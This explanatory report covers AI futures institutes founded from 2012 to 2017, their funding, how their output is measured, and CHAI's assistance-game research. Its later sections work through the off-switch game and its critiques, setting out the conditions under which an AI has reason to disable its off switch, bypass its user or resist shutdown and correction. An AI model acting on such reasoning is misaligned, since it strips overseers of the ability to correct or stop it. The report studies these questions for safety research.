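# Interdisciplinary AI futures institutes founded from 2012 to 2017: their output, influence, failures and organisational designs

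## Which institutes are these, and why were they founded?

Between 2012 and 2017, universities and private donors in Britain and the United States set up a group of research bodies, which this report calls AI futures institutes, to study how artificial intelligence might affect humanity over decades. They brought philosophers and social scientists together with computer scientists because their founders thought the subject was too large for any one discipline. Cambridge became home to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The University of California, Berkeley, became home to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and Oxford to the Governance of AI Program, which later became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (both are called GovAI here). Stanford began hosting the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial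 Intelligence (AI100), which reports every five years. Volunteers in Boston started the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which makes grants and runs campaigns.

Much of their research concerns alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of the rest concerns AI governance, which means both the rules, institutions and norms that steer how people build and use AI and the study of them. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that funded several of the institutes, used the term in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* to cover politics and informal norms as well as laws, and other institutions as well as governments.

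An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Some sources omit the second part, which covers futures in which people survive but can never recover. *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, a University of Cambridge page for donors about CSER, mentions only threats to the existence of the species.

Most of these institutes started on soft money, meaning time-limited grants and gifts that pay salaries, rather than on a university's permanent budget. The clear exception is AI100, whose endowment should last as long as Stanford does, according to *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016). A spin-out is a research group that leaves its host to become a separate organisation, as GovAI did when it left Oxford in 2021.

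### Which bodies belong to the wave

This report covers institutes that started between 2012 and 2017, treat AI's long-term effects as a main concern, and combine humanities or social science with technical research. CSER, CFI and AI100 clearly meet these criteria. FLI meets them loosely, because it mainly funds research rather than doing it. CHAI's founding team consisted of seven computer scientists and one psychologist, so the humanities had little presence there from the start. GovAI's founding date depends on which stage counts as its start. GovAI dates the centre to 2018, the Oxford programme that preceded it to 2017, and an earlier group at Yale to 2016.

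Three other institutes fail the rule, but the record is hard to understand without them. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005, too early to qualify, but most of the later founders copied it, worked with it or came from it. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018, a year too late, and studied how to do the most good, with AI as one topic among many. It is the closest to a matched case for FHI, because both were at Oxford, shared a major funder and have since closed. The AI Now Institute at New York University was founded in the right period and is interdisciplinary, but it focuses on the present. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* describes a centre for the study of civil rights, biased data, labour and safety in systems already in use. Comparing AI Now with the others therefore helps test whether attention to the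 distant future helped or hindered them.

### The Oxford model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI with a three-year term and no guarantee of renewal. The main source for its history is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's account that Sandberg warned was neither unbiased nor complete. He gave most of the credit for the institute's existence to James Martin, the donor behind what is now the Oxford Martin School. Martin's funding totalled £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, roughly £200,000 a year, and in the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director. They took what other grants they could get. The first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, and the staff wrote the promised papers while trying to keep time free for the questions they cared about.

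Their method was to find a neglected topic, show that someone could make progress on it, attract people to it, and hand it on once the work could continue without them. Sandberg compares this to a greenhouse. AI was one of the later topics. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. FHI held its first AI conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind spoke and a draft of the book circulated. It hired technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

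CSER was the first offshoot. Its founders were the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who gave the seed money. They announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funds. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, did much of the work of setting it up and became its first executive director.

*Superintelligence* does not account for all of these institutes, since CSER was founded two years before the book came out. AI100 began separately, within the AI profession. Eric Horvitz had commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and in early 2014 he proposed to Stanford that the panel's work continue for a century. The book did affect funding. Sandberg reported that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book, and the University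 of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) likewise linked the institute's growth to the book's success.

### Puerto Rico and the grants of 2015

In January 2015 FLI, then about a year old, held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Tallinn, a co-founder of both FLI and CSER, paid for it, and CSER helped to organise it. According to CSER (2015), the meeting produced a paper on research priorities that covered law, economics and ethics as well as engineering, and leading AI researchers signed an open letter in support. Elon Musk, an adviser to CSER, then gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial.

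FLI's call for proposals drew nearly 300 applicants. FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, an average of under $200,000 each (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Three teams worked on how machines could learn people's preferences by watching them. Others studied explanations of AI decisions, the economics of AI, and human control of weapons. FLI kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whatever looked most promising later.

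The best account of how the programme worked is Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Musk's share of this round was capped at $6 million, and FLI had to pay it out at $2 million a year for three years, which made it nearly impossible to spend the full amount if any project lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund every proposal the panel had ranked among the strongest. Its staff thought it very unlikely that the programme would have funded the extra projects without its grant, but fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere. They gave more weight to encouraging a new field.

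They also had complaints. FLI had no paid staff, the timetable was tight, and finalists heard that bids under $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that this put off some strong groups at leading institutions, and that it may partly explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. That gap proved more serious than it looked in 2015, because deep learning went on to produce nearly all the systems that now worry people.

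The largest award, £1 million, went to a joint research centre of FHI and CSER. The University of Oxford announced that the award would make FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI. The field must have been tiny for a share of £1 million to have that effect.

### The centres that followed

Small project grants run out after three years at most, and the organisers wanted something permanent. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity with no particular interest in AI, held an open competition for new centres and asked for "bold, disruptive thinking". The trust's director, Gordon Marshall, presented the winners as an investment in "discovery-led research" at a time of pressure on scholarly funding, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. CFI was one of four winners and received £10 million over ten years for a proposal that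 CSER had developed with Cambridge's humanities research centre. Price directed CFI, with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as deputy and partner groups at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) acknowledged that the centre built on FHI, the Puerto Rico meeting and Musk's programme. He also thought the grant's length mattered as much as its size, because it let young researchers expect a career in the subject. The grant would pay for about ten postdoctoral posts.

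Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, led CFI's Berkeley group and had $340,000 in funding from FLI. In August 2016 he launched CHAI with $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. This was about $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million he thought the centre could spend in its first year and the $7 million a year he hoped for later. Open Philanthropy (2016) knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial support soon, and believed that Russell would not announce a centre without that support. The evidence that an institute owes its existence to one grant is therefore stronger for CHAI than for any other in the group.

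GovAI began more modestly. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* (2017) records a grant of $299,320 from Open Philanthropy for Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist, to hire two research assistants and spend part of the next year at FHI. A follow-up gift of £323,646 went to Oxford. Sandberg wrote that people at FHI had by then concluded that a technical solution to AI safety would not be enough if nobody could get developers and states to adopt it.

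A few people and one funder link most of these institutes. Tallinn helped found two of them. Bostrom directed FHI and led CFI's Oxford group, while Russell was involved in CFI and CHAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh moved from FHI to CSER, helped win CFI's funding and now sits on GovAI's board. Open Philanthropy gave money to FLI's programme, FHI, CHAI, GovAI and GPI. The institutes are therefore better treated as branches of one network, with AI100 and AI Now outside it, than as nine separate experiments.

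| Institute | Founded | Host at founding | Founders or first leaders | First large grant | Disciplines | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2005 | Oxford | Nick Bostrom | £1.3m from James Martin's school, 2006–2012 | Philosophy, computer science, mathematics, economics | Closed April 2024 |
| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Tallinn's seed gift; £1m from FLI, jointly with FHI (2015) | Philosophy, astrophysics and software among its founders | Active |
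| FLI | 2014 | None (Boston non-profit) | Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark and others | $10m from Elon Musk (2015) | Grantees in computer science, law, policy, economics | Active |
| AI100 | 2014 | Stanford | Eric Horvitz | Permanent endowment | Computer science, sociology, ethics, economics | Active; third report in autumn 2026 |
| CFI | 2016 | Cambridge | Huw Price, Zoubin Ghahramani | £10m over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust | Computer science, philosophy, social and cognitive science | Active at last confirmation (August 2025) |
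| CHAI | 2016 | Berkeley | Stuart Russell | $5.56m over five years from Open Philanthropy | Computer science, some psychology | Active |
| GovAI | 2017 | Oxford, within FHI | Allan Dafoe | $299,320 from Open Philanthropy, through Yale | Political science, regulation, AI forecasting | Active; independent since 2021 |
| AI Now | 2017 | New York University | Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker | Not stated at launch | Computer science, law, economics | Active |
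| GPI | 2018 | Oxford | Hilary Greaves | £2.4m over five years from Open Philanthropy | Philosophy, economics, psychology | Closed July 2025 |

### What the founders set out to do

CSER's stated goal was to "steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards the safe use of powerful technology, and so to give humanity a long-term future. Nobody can check whether it has secured that future, but one can look at whether Cambridge academics have spent time on the problem. CFI's aim was broader in subject and easier to test. Price wrote in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that the mission was "to build a new interdisciplinary community of researchers" with strong links to technologists and to policy. He called CFI's ten projects, which ranged from value alignment to the stories people tell about AI, the root structure of that community, so the projects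 were meant to recruit researchers as well as produce findings.

In *Reflections and Framing* (2014), his founding memo for AI100, Horvitz listed loss of control among the topics for study and asked for research that would either show the feared outcomes to be infeasible or make them less likely. But he expected slow adoption of useful AI in medicine and transport to remain the larger problem. He planned for study panels to assess the field every five years and offer guidance, with an archive so that later panels could see what earlier ones had thought.

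Dafoe's programme had the most specific agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), which records a $276,000 grant, lists four subjects in its abstract: Chinese AI research and policy thought, relations between governments and AI companies, ways to verify agreements on AI, and the properties of AI systems that would shape how states approach them. Dafoe argued that safe development would need institutions that did not yet exist, and that academics had hardly begun to design them.

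CHAI was to work on value alignment. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes this as training machines to understand what a person really wants instead of relying on their initial programming. One proposed method was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety a normal part of AI research. It forecast a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers.

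## How can the output of such an institute be measured?

Open Philanthropy's forecast for CHAI could be checked after two years. Most of the founders' aims were vaguer, so people judge an institute by things they can observe. They count papers and citations, read outside reviews and official accounts of the institute's influence, and follow the careers of former staff, though all of these measures can mislead.

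### Papers and citations

FHI's early record shows that a publication count is a weak measure of output. According to Sandberg, the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters and 5 books in its first 20 months, from November 2005 to July 2007. That is 88 items from a paid research staff of four, or about 13 per person per year. The rate is so high that unpaid associates or very short pieces probably account for some of it. Sandberg also lists 32 papers in preparation and 20 reprints and translations, so the total could be as low as 40 or as high as 140, depending on what one counts.

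Sandberg conceded that a fair amount of this work "might have been" done to fulfil grants rather than because it was relevant, though he added that FHI also published many widely cited works in its core fields. The institute then relied on whatever grants it could get, so its high count was partly a result of its lack of money. One member, in an online comment that Sandberg reprints, feared that private donors would treat the less relevant work as a reason not to give.

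A centre's score for joint papers depends on how credit is divided. Suppose a paper has 26 authors, five of whom work at one centre. Full counting gives the centre 1 point, as if its staff had written the whole paper. Fractional counting gives it its share of the authors, which is 5/26, or about 0.19. Ten such papers earn the centre 10 points by full counting and about 1.9 by fractional counting. A second centre whose staff wrote three papers without outside co-authors scores 3 by either method, so it ranks above the first only under fractional counting.

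Full counting also exaggerates the output of the whole field, because every centre with an author on the paper scores 1 for it. Fractional shares add up to one per paper, but they assume that all 26 authors did equal work. They also penalise collaboration, which most of these institutes set out to encourage.

Such overlaps are common in a network this small. The University of Cambridge's case study on CSER, *Existential Risk*, calls a report on malicious uses of AI "CSER's research output" and then says that FHI co-wrote it. Sandberg lists an economic model of growth and existential risk among FHI's results. Its lead author was an FHI intern, and GPI issued it as a working paper.

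Output per staff member is also hard to measure, because an outsider cannot easily tell how many full-time researchers produced the work. Sempere (2021) observed in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* that many organisations list affiliates who work part-time, belong to several institutes or are studying for a doctorate elsewhere.

Citations show that somebody noticed a paper, but not that they understood it. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working in an Oxford programme connected with FHI, estimated that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. Sandberg calls the claim "widely cited (and misunderstood)".

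Citation habits also differ between disciplines, and the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic assessment of university research, allows for this. Under the rules for the 2021 round, set out in REF 2021's *Index of revisions to the ‘Panel criteria and working methods’ (2019/02)* (2020), the computer science panel may use citation counts as one sign of a paper's academic significance, but the humanities panels, including philosophy, receive no citation data. No panel may use journal rankings. If a philosopher and a computer scientist write a paper together, only the computer science panel may consider its citations. A citation ranking of CHAI against CSER would partly reflect the differences between computer science and philosophy.

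### Outside reviews

The most sustained attempt to judge the work itself came from a reviewer who posts as Larks on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good with their money and careers. From 2016 to 2021, Larks published a yearly *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* for donors. Larks read the papers each organisation had produced in the past twelve months, commented on the most relevant, and compared the organisation's output with its budget. Larks discussed each paper under the first author's organisation and only mentioned the other centres involved.

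Larks never used a formula to weigh productivity against resources. In one edition, Larks admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and relied on personal judgement. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute did well in that edition because it was productive on a budget roughly a tenth the size of CSER's.

A ratio of papers to money also has problems. By Larks's figures, CHAI and CSER each spent about $1.3 million in 2021, but their ratios are hard to compare because CHAI's list included work by associated academics. Many of these academics presumably drew their salaries from other budgets, so CHAI's papers cost more than its accounts suggest. There was no ratio for FHI, which Oxford had stopped from raising funds and which could not share its finances. Larks also warned readers in 2021 to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation in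 the review, because confidentiality prevented full disclosure.

Nuño Sempere reviewed a dozen organisations working on the long-term future to see whether he could estimate their impact in numbers. For each one, he listed the questions that such an estimate would have to answer. He gave tentative answers but did not produce the estimates. He mostly left out organisations that Larks had already covered, but included FHI and CSER.

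| Institute | Larks, 2021 edition | Sempere, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | Very impressed by its past research; unable to see its finances | Thought highly of it, but found it too large to assess quickly and relied on its status |
| CSER | Thought many of its researchers did not focus on the long-term future; called one paper, on AI and competition law, excellent | About 5 researchers "aligned", 4 uncertain, 14 "unaligned or unproductive" |
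| CHAI | Very large output and better links with mainstream academia than many others; not all of it about existential risk | No entry |
| GovAI | Work at FHI "quite good" and likely to stay so; might lose prestige by leaving Oxford | "Particularly valuable work", with a very clear account of how it hoped to have an effect |

The harshest assessment in the table, Sempere's of CSER, is also the least reliable. He skimmed the past research of everyone on CSER's team page and classed them as "aligned" if he thought their work was valuable for the long-term future. By his count, between 22% and 39% of CSER's researchers were aligned, depending on how the four he was unsure about are classified.

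The label "unaligned or unproductive" covers both people who publish little and people who publish a great deal on subjects Sempere does not care about. He said that the section gave only his own impression and reported that commenters had called it "almost unfairly subjective". He also warned readers not to base real decisions on the review, since he had made significant errors in at least three of the ten entries in an earlier evaluation. The count is decent evidence that CSER had a broader agenda than donors who shared his outlook wanted, but it is a poor measure of the quality of CSER's scholarship.

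Sempere used FHI's status as what he called a lagging indicator, meaning that an institute's reputation reflects what it did some years ago. He had little else to go on, because FHI published no annual review and its latest quarterly report was over a year old. GovAI had published both an annual report and an explanation of its strategy, and its better rating may be partly due to this documentation. A contractor for FHI's biosecurity team replied that the website Sempere had relied on left out many of the people who worked with the team.

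The two reviewers agreed about CSER and GovAI, but they did not reach their views independently. Sempere referred readers to Larks's favourable comments on work from FHI and GovAI, and Larks later cited Sempere's opinion of CSER as matching Larks's own. Both also wrote for donors with much the same priorities.

*Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praises Larks's reviews for drawing general conclusions about the field, which is harder than summarising papers, but the series ended after 2021. In a discussion under Eevee's *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023), Larks explained that the reviews had become a huge and somewhat painful job, and that it was never clear how many people they helped.

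Later overviews have had other purposes. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* lists approaches and roughly how many people work on each. *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* also sorts the field by research agenda, and says that, unlike Larks's reviews, it does not mainly aim to direct donations. Both are useful guides to ideas, but they are less useful than Larks's reviews for judging whether a particular institute was worth the money spent on it.

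### The careers of former staff

Sandberg counts FHI's alumni, and the non-profits that grew up around them, among its achievements. Careers can show training and influence that publications don't. But the number of alumni depends heavily on how long an institute keeps its staff, so an institute can look more successful by this measure while it is falling apart. FHI hired people for two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them, so its number of alumni grew quickly. It then lost most of its junior researchers because of a hiring freeze that began in 2020. Sandberg writes that they have gone on to great things, but that their departure severely reduced the institute.

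It is also hard to know what the institute contributed, because FHI looked for unusually able people, many of whom would have done well elsewhere. Sempere thought that young researchers on its two-year scholars programme gained partly from the prestige of Oxford's name. That benefit is real, but it is little evidence of what they learned. A fair test would compare these researchers with applicants whom FHI narrowly rejected.

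### Official case studies

In the REF, universities also have to show what their research has changed outside academia. This impact counted for 25% of the 2021 result, according to the University of Northampton's *REF2021 Research Impact*, and the funding bodies use the results when they distribute research money. Universities describe the impact in five-page impact case studies. REF 2021's public database held 6,361 of them in June 2022.

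Expert panels judge each case on reach and significance. Reach means how much of the possible audience benefited, and how varied the beneficiaries were. Significance means how much difference the research made to them. The panel judges the two together, and the top grade, four stars, is for "outstanding impacts". Attendance at a public lecture can help to show reach, but to show significance a university needs more evidence, such as feedback from people whose understanding changed. Aberystwyth University's *Achieving Impact* advises staff that reach is considerably easier to prove than significance.

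REF panels must ignore possible future impact, and in 2021 they could consider only effects between August 2013 and December 2020. This suits a new medical treatment well enough, but it excludes most of what an institute concerned with the next century hopes to achieve. Several universities may also submit the same impact if each made a "distinct and material" contribution, according to Bournemouth University's *REF frequently asked questions* (2019). This is close to full counting, so anyone who adds up case studies will count some changes more than once.

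A university also has good reason to flatter itself, since it chooses and writes the cases it submits and a high score brings money and publicity. Northampton, for instance, advertises on its website that the panel rated all of its impact in education as world-leading or internationally excellent. A university has little to gain from describing times when officials ignored its advice, or from dwelling on what other people contributed.

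The REF 2021 rules contain some safeguards. Evidence should be verifiable by others, testimonials should stick to facts and state whether the witness took part in the events, and auditors may check the claims. Much of the evidence still comes from partners. Six of the twelve sources that the University of Cambridge listed for CSER are testimonials, including one from the president of FLI, which shares a founder with CSER. The source listed for a claim of "significant influence" on a European Commission paper is a copy of the advice that CSER submitted, which does not prove that anyone followed it. Cambridge's public account of CFI, *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight*, also relies on praise from a civil servant whose team CFI had helped.

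These case studies also shape how people see British research as a whole. The funding bodies commissioned RAND Europe (2023) to study the sector's impact as the case studies describe it. But they are selected successes, so they cannot show how often research has no effect. According to the University of St Andrews, the next round, in 2029, will add "rigour" to the existing criteria of reach and significance.

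### Cited, adopted, or would not have happened otherwise

Case studies tend to run together claims of very different strength. A scale with three steps helps to separate them.

The weakest claim is that somebody cited the work, which is easy to check. For example, a House of Lords committee cited the malicious-use report in a footnote. The citation shows that the committee's staff knew of the report, but they may have found it through an institute's reputation or a quick search, and it may not have changed any of the committee's recommendations.

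A stronger claim is that somebody adopted a proposal. Supporting it requires a dated recommendation, a later decision that matches it, and some sign that the decision-makers had read the recommendation. Cambridge points out that OpenAI delayed publishing some results in 2019, after the same report had urged more caution about publication. The order of events fits, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay.

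The strongest claim is that the change would not have happened without the institute. Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly, but useful evidence would include drafts from before and after the advice, records of who else was proposing the same thing, and the recollections of officials who owe the institute nothing. A testimonial from a grateful partner is much weaker evidence, because people rarely know what they would have done without the help they received.

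The scale measures whether an institute caused a result, not how important the result was, so even a claim that passes the hardest test may concern something small. Cambridge quotes the coordinator of a parliamentary group for future generations as saying that the group would not exist without CSER's research. That may well be true, since CSER's researchers helped to create it. But Sempere reported in 2021 that, by the group's own account, it had not yet changed any government policy.

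## What did they contribute to technical alignment research?

That scale suits alignment research because developers publish at least an outline of how they train and test their models. Researchers have cited CHAI's theory for ten years, but there is no public sign that any frontier developer uses it to train models. FHI's most widely used technical product was a set of test questions, which several companies adopted. CFI mostly worked on how to measure what machines can do.

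### The assistance game

Designers usually set a machine's goal with a fixed reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is. People are bad at writing these rules. If a robot vacuum cleaner earns a point each time it picks up dirt, its best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and pick it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes this example from the textbook that Russell co-wrote and proposes a different way to set the goal.

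Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, already offered a way to avoid writing the rule down. The four Berkeley researchers saw two problems with it. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted their goal would want coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by telling the robot to maximise the person's reward instead of its own. The harder problem is that the method assumes the person acts as an expert would if nobody were watching. But someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they don't stop to show the robot where the spare supplies are.

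The authors called their alternative cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now often call it an assistance game. Its two players are a human and a robot, and it runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state of the world and a parameter, θ, that represents what the human wants. The human sees θ. The robot knows only how likely each value is.
2. On each turn, both players see the current state, s, and choose their actions, a_H and a_R.
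3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and see what the other did.
4. The state changes in a way that depends on both actions, and the next turn begins.

The players try to maximize their total reward, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. Since the robot and the human share this reward, the robot gains by finding out θ and the human gains by revealing it, so nobody has to program learning or teaching as separate goals.

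A small example from the paper shows why the human would teach the robot. The players make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, the human slightly prefers paperclips. If she makes two paperclips, the robot will infer that she prefers them and make 90 more, for a total value of 47.8. If she makes one of each, a robot that infers her preference is weak will make 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.04 on her own turn and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

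Finding the best pair of plans for two cooperating players who know different things is, in general, among the hardest problems in computer science. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it is much easier in assistance games, though still hard. Only θ is hidden from the robot, so a single planner can solve the game by tracking the robot's current probabilities for θ.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested assistance games on people, who worked with a robot on a task involving ingredients and recipes. They did better with an assistance-game robot than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, though many described behaving in much the same way with both. People apparently teach without being told to, and only the assistance-game robot made full use of that teaching.

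The idea predates CHAI, since the paper came out in June 2016, two months before the centre launched. Alan Fern and colleagues had published a related model in 2014, in which a digital assistant infers a user's hidden goal, but they treated the user as part of the environment rather than as a player. CHAI deserves credit for the decade of work that followed.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can achieve nothing once it is off. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examined whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason.

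In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot knows only its possible values and their probabilities. The robot has three choices. It can act at once, which yields E[U], the average value of U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or press the off switch.

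A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U in the first case and 0 in the second, which is max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average, E[max(U, 0)], is never less than E[U] or 0, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

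Suppose that U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Payoff if U = 10 | Payoff if U = −5 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational human | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −5e | 6 − 8e |

Deferring beats acting by 2 points, because in 40% of cases the human prevents a loss of 5. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring pays 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 6 − 8e. This is more than the 4 points from acting only if e is below 0.25. If she makes the wrong choice more than a quarter of the time, the robot has a reason to disable the switch, even though its only goal is her welfare.

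Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a gentler model of error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. They also assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best choice is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which is steep if her decisions follow U closely. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore defers more readily when it is unsure and she is discerning, and less readily when it is confident and she often overrules it. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler has poor judgement, so nobody would want the car to let the toddler switch it off.

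A designer cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified increased its deference but reduced its value to the human. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. That matters for today's AI agents, which can take a huge number of actions.

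### Where the argument fails

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* treats this result as an important step towards provably beneficial machines. Much of the later work has tested how far the proof depends on its assumptions.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how small the advantage of deferring can become. An assistant is considering booking a hotel for Alice and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant misreads her answer slightly more than 1% of the time, asking is no longer better. Neth also doubts that machines will always value information. The proof assumes that they update their beliefs perfectly, which takes too much computation in realistic cases, and a machine that expects to update badly can have good reason to refuse even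 free information.

CHAI's own researchers found another weakness. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers a machine that may know things the human does not. In the paper's example, an assistant has to delete files from a computer. The user knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code is of the old or the new type. Each combination is equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while new code is worth −5 and +5. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes only on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

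In that example, bypassing the human benefits her on average, so the assistant is not misaligned. But an observer who sees a machine ignore its off switch cannot easily tell whether it is helping. Garber and colleagues also found that the obvious remedies of giving the human more information, or the machine less, sometimes make the machine defer less often. They also note that the original result holds only if getting human feedback has no downside. In the numerical example above, a delay that lost the human more than 2 points would outweigh the benefit of asking.

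These problems arise even when the machine has an accurate model of what people might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens when the model is wrong. In one example, a system has a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function. A risky action is really worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe action is worth 1. The faulty system values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is always more than 1, so it always takes the risk. There is a 5% chance that the system is faulty and θ is 1, in which case the human loses 50. This alone reduces the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in the other cases.

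Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates no benefit from obeying it. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the command, the human can get an average of 0.9, but a faulty system will still bypass the button if it can find a way. Carey, whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supported, concluded that one small, carefully checked shutdown module is safer than relying on a perfect model of human values. MIRI is a Berkeley non-profit that has studied alignment since long before CHAI existed.

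The best-known objection also comes from MIRI's side. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* starts from a limitation that *The Off-Switch Game* itself acknowledges, namely that the human's decision is the game's only source of information about U. A more capable machine could disable the switch, learn what people want by watching them, and then act. In the numerical example, that would earn it the full 6 points, minus any points lost in learning, whereas deferring to a fallible human earns 6 − 8e. Once the machine has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. If it can foresee that point, it may already have reason to resist shutdown.

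Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because it is uncertain about the colour, people argue that it should let them switch it off and take over. Instead, it asks them the colour, learns that it is red, and carries on filling the universe with paperclips.

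The same blog post includes a short debate between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Russell replied that a machine that starts with broad uncertainty and learns gradually would still allow itself to be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper. He also thought critics undervalued the shift from writing down human values to writing down a method for learning them. A programmer who cannot work out the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write a program that does. Yudkowsky agreed that a method for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he argued that if the method is slightly wrong, the machine will learn the wrong values and then have no reason to accept correction.

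The disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can specify the starting assumptions well enough. If the machine's initial beliefs include what people really want, and it interprets their behaviour correctly, full learning is harmless because the machine ends up doing what they want. Otherwise, it will become confident in a mistake. The critics have the stronger argument about the off switch, because people need one most when the designers have made an error they do not know about, and the proof offers little assurance in that case. The proof does usefully establish a narrower point, that overconfidence makes machines hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for systems that estimate preferences by machine learning. When people are imperfectly rational, such a system will keep its off switch only if it accounts for its own uncertainty.

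The conditions have changed little since 2016. Carey returned to the subject with Tom Everitt in *Human Control* (2023), which proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should under several conditions, including that people never ask for shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows everything they have observed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists requirements of calibrated uncertainty, a sufficiently rational human, and no better source of the same information.

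### Interruptible agents at FHI

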